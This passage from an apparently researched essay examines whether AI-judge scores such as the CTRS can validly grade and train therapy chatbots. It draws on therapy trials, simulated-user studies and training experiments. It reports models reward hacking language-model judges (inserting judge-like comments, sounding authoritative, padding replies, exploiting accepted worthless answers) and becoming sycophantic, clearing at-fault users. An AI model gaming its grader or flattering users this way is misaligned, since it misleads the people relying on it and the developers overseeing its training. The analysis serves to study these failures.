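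Those trials are better evidence that a chatbot can help people than any CTRS score. But they don't show whether a version that scored higher would have helped more, which a developer who trains on the scale needs to know. Herbener notes of his own study that visible skill in delivering therapy is not the same as effectiveness.

A trial that randomly assigned people to low- and high-scoring chatbots could test this directly. It could be much smaller than a similar trial with human therapists, because training changes a chatbot's ratings much more. In TherapyGym, the practitioners' ratings rose by about 2.5 points per item. The standard deviation among therapists in the Stockholm and Mainz studies was only 0.5 to 0.7 points, so the chatbot's ratings rose by roughly four or five of those standard deviations. The feedback in Mainz changed trainees' ratings by less than one standard deviation.

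If each standard deviation of competence improves outcomes by only 0.07 standard deviations, the average correlation in the 2010 review, then a gain of 4.5 standard deviations in competence would improve outcomes by about 0.3 standard deviations. A trial with about 320 people would have an 80% chance of detecting that effect, whereas a trial of feedback like that in Mainz would need 13,000. This calculation assumes that the relationship stays linear far beyond the range of competence seen in human therapists, so the true benefit could be much smaller or even negative. The low-scoring chatbot would also have to be safe enough to offer to people in distress, which rules out the untrained version from TherapyGym.

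## How far does the therapy evidence apply to AI conversations?

The therapy evidence applies only in part. It gives good reason to doubt that small score differences between decent chatbots matter to users. It is a much weaker argument against using scores to catch bad conversations, because supervised therapists seldom do as badly as a poor chatbot. It probably also makes training a chatbot on its scores look safer than it is, because reinforcement learning optimizes for a score much more strongly than any supervisor does.

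### What the therapy studies covered

Power and colleagues excluded treatment by internet or telephone, so their average correlation of 0.17 between competence and outcome comes from face-to-face therapy. The nearest human equivalent to a chatbot conversation is Ieso's typed CBT, where the amount therapists wrote about change methods correlated at roughly 0.06 with improvement. That measures quantity, not skill, so it is unclear whether competence matters more or less when people type.

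Chatbot conversations are also far more plentiful than recorded therapy sessions, but this is of limited help because everyone who uses the same version of a chatbot has, in effect, the same therapist. A company with three versions has only three therapists, even if it has millions of conversations. Within one version, a correlation between scores and outcomes could be estimated very precisely and still mostly reflect differences between users.

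The bigger advantage is that developers can randomly assign thousands of users to different versions of an AI, which clinics can't do with therapists. This strengthens the case for grading only if developers run these experiments.

### Telling bad conversations from adequate ones

Researchers who study therapists mostly compare competent people with each other, but chatbots vary much more in competence. In Huang and colleagues' tests, average scores ranged from 0.09 of the maximum, for an untrained model with 1.7 billion parameters, to 0.83 for the best general-purpose model. The gap is more than four points per item, whereas therapists' scores in the Stockholm and Mainz studies had a standard deviation of 0.5 to 0.7 points.

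If scores are three times as spread out among chatbots as among therapists, correcting for range restriction raises a correlation of 0.17 to 0.46, and one of 0.07 to 0.21. This assumes that benefit rises linearly with score across the wider range, which nobody has tested. Still, a chatbot scoring 0.09 is plausibly worse for people than one scoring 0.6, even if the therapy studies can't show a difference between 0.55 and 0.6.

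The known-groups test on human counselling sessions also supports using scores this way. The judge gave the low-quality sessions much lower CTRS scores and flagged inappropriate medical advice in 48% of them, compared with 7% of the high-quality sessions.

The wide range doesn't help with training, however, because the algorithm in TherapyGym only compares conversations between the same chatbot and the same simulated patient. It takes four at a time and divides the differences between their scores by the standard deviation of those four scores. If the four score 0.58, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.62, the best one is reinforced as strongly as if the scores had been 0.20, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.60. So the algorithm acts on small differences between similar conversations, where the therapy evidence for the scores is weakest.

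### Harms that show in the text

Some failures are bad however weakly ratings correlate with outcomes. If a user writes that he has bought pills to kill himself and the chatbot replies with a breathing exercise, the reply is wrong whatever a follow-up questionnaire would show. An AI judge can find this failure in the transcript and, unlike a human supervisor, can read every conversation.

The difficulty is false alarms. Suppose a chatbot mishandles a crisis in 50 of 10,000 conversations, and the judge catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The judge would flag about 540 conversations, of which 40 would be real failures. That list would be useful for a person to check, but a poor basis for automatic decisions. TherapyGym's judge had this problem even though crisis failures were common in its test conversations.

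Other harms are hard to see in any single message. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that developers should optimise language models for people's well-being, describes reports of users who became increasingly detached from reality. They had said they were afraid or unsure about what was happening to them, and the assistant kept affirming their interpretation when it could have suggested a mundane explanation. Relatives who read the conversations described ordinary supportive language that the user came to treat as confirmation. A judge that scored those replies one at a time might rate many of them highly for empathy.

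### Conversations with no agreed treatment

A CTRS rater knows what the therapist is supposed to be doing, but most people who talk to a chatbot haven't asked for CBT or any other treatment. If a woman asks whether to leave her job, no manual prescribes the techniques to use. Adherence therefore has no meaning, and a competence rating is only the judge's opinion of what would help her.

Ordinary chats also lack an agreed measure of outcome. A depressed client can fill in the PHQ-9 at the start and end of treatment, but there is no equivalent for a woman who asks for advice about a job, and it might take two years to find out whether the advice was good. This weakens the case for grading, though not for every kind of request. If someone asks for help with a spreadsheet formula, a grader can test whether the formula works.

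User approval is not a reliable measure of whether a conversation helped, because people can approve of replies that do them no good. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more often than people did, even when users mentioned manipulating or deceiving someone. In experiments, people who talked to a sycophantic model (one that flatters and agrees too readily) trusted it more, but they also became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the conflict they had described.

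### Reading instead of listening

Therapy raters have usually heard the session, while most language-model judges only read a transcript. Few studies compare the two methods directly. In *Development and Testing of a Novel Measure to Assess Fidelity of Implementation*, three people rated a brief intervention for fear of cancer recurrence. One listened to the four available recordings, and the other two read transcripts. Their consistency was moderate to excellent, but their total scores differed noticeably. The researchers suggest that the two readers missed intonation and stress, which would have helped them judge the alliance. That is plausible, but with only one listener, the difference could just as well be due to the individual raters.

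Studies of software have more data, but the software rates the client's state rather than the therapist's skill. In *CBT-Audio* (2026), models estimated how distressed clients were in recordings of CBT. Models that had only the transcript underestimated one woman's distress because they missed her hesitation and near-tearful voice. They overestimated another client's distress because the words suggested high anxiety but the delivery was light. But sound misled the models in some cases, including one where the transcript alone correctly indicated that the client was calm.

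*Does the Voice Matter?* (2026) tested whether models could detect frustration in calls to a clinical voice agent. Across two frontier models, performance was 4.9 percentage points higher with audio than with transcripts (95% interval 0.9 to 9.1). A third, openly available model did worse with audio on the real calls. Transcripts worked especially poorly for short turns, where a word like "fine" can be ambiguous.

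These differences are fairly small, and *It Is Hard to Read Minds without Words* offers a reason. It reviews research on how people infer others' thoughts and feelings, and finds that words consistently matter more than tone or body language. So a transcript probably keeps most of what a rater needs. None of this research tests whether ratings from recordings predict clients' outcomes better than ratings from transcripts do. Power and colleagues accepted both kinds of rating but did not compare them.

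The transcript of a typed conversation includes everything either side said, so grading from text seems to suit chatbots better than therapists. But neither the chatbot nor a judge reading the transcript can tell that a user is crying. The judge therefore won't mark the chatbot down for failing to notice, and only the user could report the mistake.

### Simulated clients

Simulated users have no later life in which to feel better or worse, and they may also behave differently from real users during the conversation. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that simulated users were more sycophantic than real ones and tried harder to form a relationship with the model. They were highly sycophantic from their first reply and became more so, while real users' sycophancy increased only slightly over the conversation.

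Sycophancy also escalated with real people, because each side's flattery encouraged more from the other, but with simulated users the model became less sycophantic after the user became more so. A developer who tested a chatbot only on simulated users could conclude that it corrects itself, and miss the kind of spiral that families have described. Scores from simulated conversations therefore seem to be weaker evidence, even if the judge is excellent.

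### Why training can break a correlation

A correlation describes how scores and benefit vary together in the conversations researchers studied. Training an AI model produces conversations unlike those, so the correlation may no longer hold.

Suppose a judge's score is the sum of two things, points for working on the user's problem and points for reassurance. In fact, each point of work helps the user by 1, and each point of reassurance does harm of ½, perhaps because it discourages people from acting:

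benefit = work − ½ × reassurance

The table has four conversations from before training and three from after it.

| Conversation | Work | Reassurance | Score | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Untrained B | 3 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Untrained C | 5 | 4 | 9 | 3 |
| Untrained D | 7 | 4 | 11 | 5 |
| Trained E | 7 | 6 | 13 | 4 |
| Trained F | 7 | 8 | 15 | 3 |
| Trained G | 7 | 10 | 17 | 2 |

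Before training, the correlation between score and benefit is 0.96, which is very high for therapy research. Even reassurance alone correlates with benefit at 0.83, because the conversations with more reassurance also contain more work. Training then raises the score, but the chatbot can't manage more than 7 points of work, so beyond that it can raise its score only by reassuring people more. Among the trained conversations, the correlation between score and benefit is −1. The highest-scoring conversation, at 17, has the same benefit as an untrained conversation that scored 5.

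Training on this judge would have helped until the score reached 11 and done harm after that, and the scores would not have shown where the change occurred. Benefit falls whenever training adds more than two points of reassurance for each point of work. The effect of training therefore depends on which habits the model can most easily increase, which a correlation from conversations with an untrained model doesn't measure.

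Therapists can also learn to please a rater, but they rarely get as far as a chatbot trained on ratings. The Mainz trainees received five reports per patient, whereas the TherapyGym chatbot went through 280 rounds of adjustment, each based on 64 scored conversations. The chatbot's ratings rose by far more than ratings differ between therapists in the studies that produced the published correlations.

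Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested what determines which bad habit a model picks up. They first taught models some worthless answers that a judge might accept, such as a lone bracket, then trained them on maths problems with a language model as the judge. For each worthless answer, they multiplied how often the model gave it before this training by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 of the main runs where the model learned to exploit the judge, it first exploited the answer with the highest product. The judge's overall accuracy did not reliably predict whether it could be exploited. Of two related judges, the more accurate one was exploitable in all three runs on hard problems, and the less accurate one in only one.

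If the same holds in conversation, developers should worry most about behaviors that language models already show often and judges rate highly, such as offering comfort. In this respect the CTRS is a better target than a general rating of warmth, because it gives credit for agendas and homework, which the untrained chatbot hardly ever offered. TherapyGym's checks found no crude exploitation. But Lyu and colleagues also saw none within 300 steps when they had not planted the bad answers, so a short training run that goes well doesn't prove that a longer one would go well.

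### Models trained on judges' scores

In several recent experiments, scores rose without a real improvement. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) used problems with known answers, so the researchers could see when accuracy began to fall. Under ordinary training against a language-model judge, the reward kept rising after that point. The model learned to sound authoritative, declare problems flawed and insert comments written to look like the judge's own. The researchers point out that without the known answers, a developer can't tell when to stop training. A developer of a therapy chatbot always has this problem unless someone follows up with the users.

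*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) found similar problems in conversation. Models trained against a small judge model wrote very long replies, needlessly reaffirmed what the other person had said, repeated recent turns word for word and asked superfluous questions. When the researchers filtered out some of these habits and rewarded suitable length, the models developed others. Some of these habits resemble the reflections and questions that raters count in motivational interviewing. They were less effective on a stronger judge that wasn't used in training, which is a good reason to check with a second judge.

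Empathy scores have the same weakness. In *Echo-N1* (2025), training on a simple empathy score soon pushed the score to its maximum, and performance on new data then got worse. Adding a score for the reasoning behind each answer largely prevented this. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that models trained to be warmer also became more sycophantic.

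Some experiments have had better results. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026), a judge scored replies on how well they understood the user, how warmly they were written and whether they met an unspoken need. Training on those scores raised empathy and changed most other test results only slightly, although two fell by about 0.06. It did not correct the model's sycophancy. In *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), 15 annotators with backgrounds related to psychology chose the replies of a model trained on an adaptable rubric 51.5% of the time, about twice as often as those of either of two other models. That result is encouraging but limited, because the annotators were judging text, as the CTRS raters were.

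### Models trained on users' reactions

The most informative experiment for transcript grading examines what a judge picks up from the user. It builds on *RLVER* (2025), which trains a model using a simulated user's reported emotion score as the reward. *RLVER* reports that a medium-sized model trained this way matched leading commercial models on a test of emotional support and kept its general reasoning ability.

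About a quarter of RLVER's simulated users privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) varied that share from 0% to 50% and kept the rest of training the same. They gave each model 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a conflict. The forum's readers had judged half of the posters at fault. The researchers counted how often each model told a poster they were not in the wrong, without naming any fault.

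Before training, the model did this for 34% of the posters who were at fault. Training without validation-seeking users left the rate almost unchanged, and each 10-point increase in the share of validation-seeking users raised it by 3 to 4 points. Asking the model to say directly if they were wrong hardly helped posters. The rate rose 11 points for them, compared with 13 for those who made no request.

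The model hadn't lost its ability to tell the two groups apart. It also cleared more of the posters who really weren't at fault. On the average trends that Zhang and colleagues report, going from no validation-seekers to 50% would change the model's behaviour roughly as follows:

| | Before training | Trained with 50% validation-seekers |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared, not at fault | 61% | 79% |
| Cleared, at fault | 34% | 49% |
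| Correlation between being cleared and not being at fault | 0.27 | 0.31 |

The correlation rises slightly even though half of the people at fault now hear that they did nothing wrong. A developer who checked only whether the correlation persisted after training would therefore miss the harm. Common tests of sycophancy and emotional intelligence did not detect it either.

Zhang and colleagues also replaced the emotion score with a language model's rating of the whole conversation. This judge didn't know what the user wanted, and its instructions didn't mention agreement. Raising the share of validation-seekers from zero to 50% still increased the rate at which the model cleared at-fault posters who had asked for honesty, though by 13 points instead of 17. With no validation-seekers, the judge's ratings didn't raise that rate. The increase with validation-seekers probably occurred because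 the judge could read the users' reactions. Its ratings correlated at 0.76 with the emotion scores, so it was partly grading how pleased the user was.

Human raters can also score a therapist too highly because the client is cheerful. In therapy research, this error only inflates the correlation between ratings and outcomes, but when ratings are used to train a model, it teaches the model to please people.

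Models that other developers have released show a similar pattern. Of the six that Zhang and colleagues could test, five were more likely than the models they were built from to clear at-fault posters who had asked for honesty. Kardia-R1 did so 64% of the time, compared with 30% for its original. According to *Kardia-R1* (2025), annotators with psychology training had preferred its replies to those of GPT-4o, particularly for empathy. The comparisons with the original models are weaker evidence than the experiment, because the models differ from their originals in many ways. *Position* also notes a well-known commercial case, in which OpenAI withdrew updates that had made its model too flattering.

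The experiment also has limits. The users were simulated, the researchers mostly trained one small model, and results varied between runs. Real users may be easier or harder to please with validation than simulated ones.

Telling the model what each user wanted did not solve the problem, because the model then cleared nearly everyone who wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault, and was stricter with the others. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding simulated users who respond well to being challenged. They also tried penalising unwarranted validation directly, but this worked in only some training runs.
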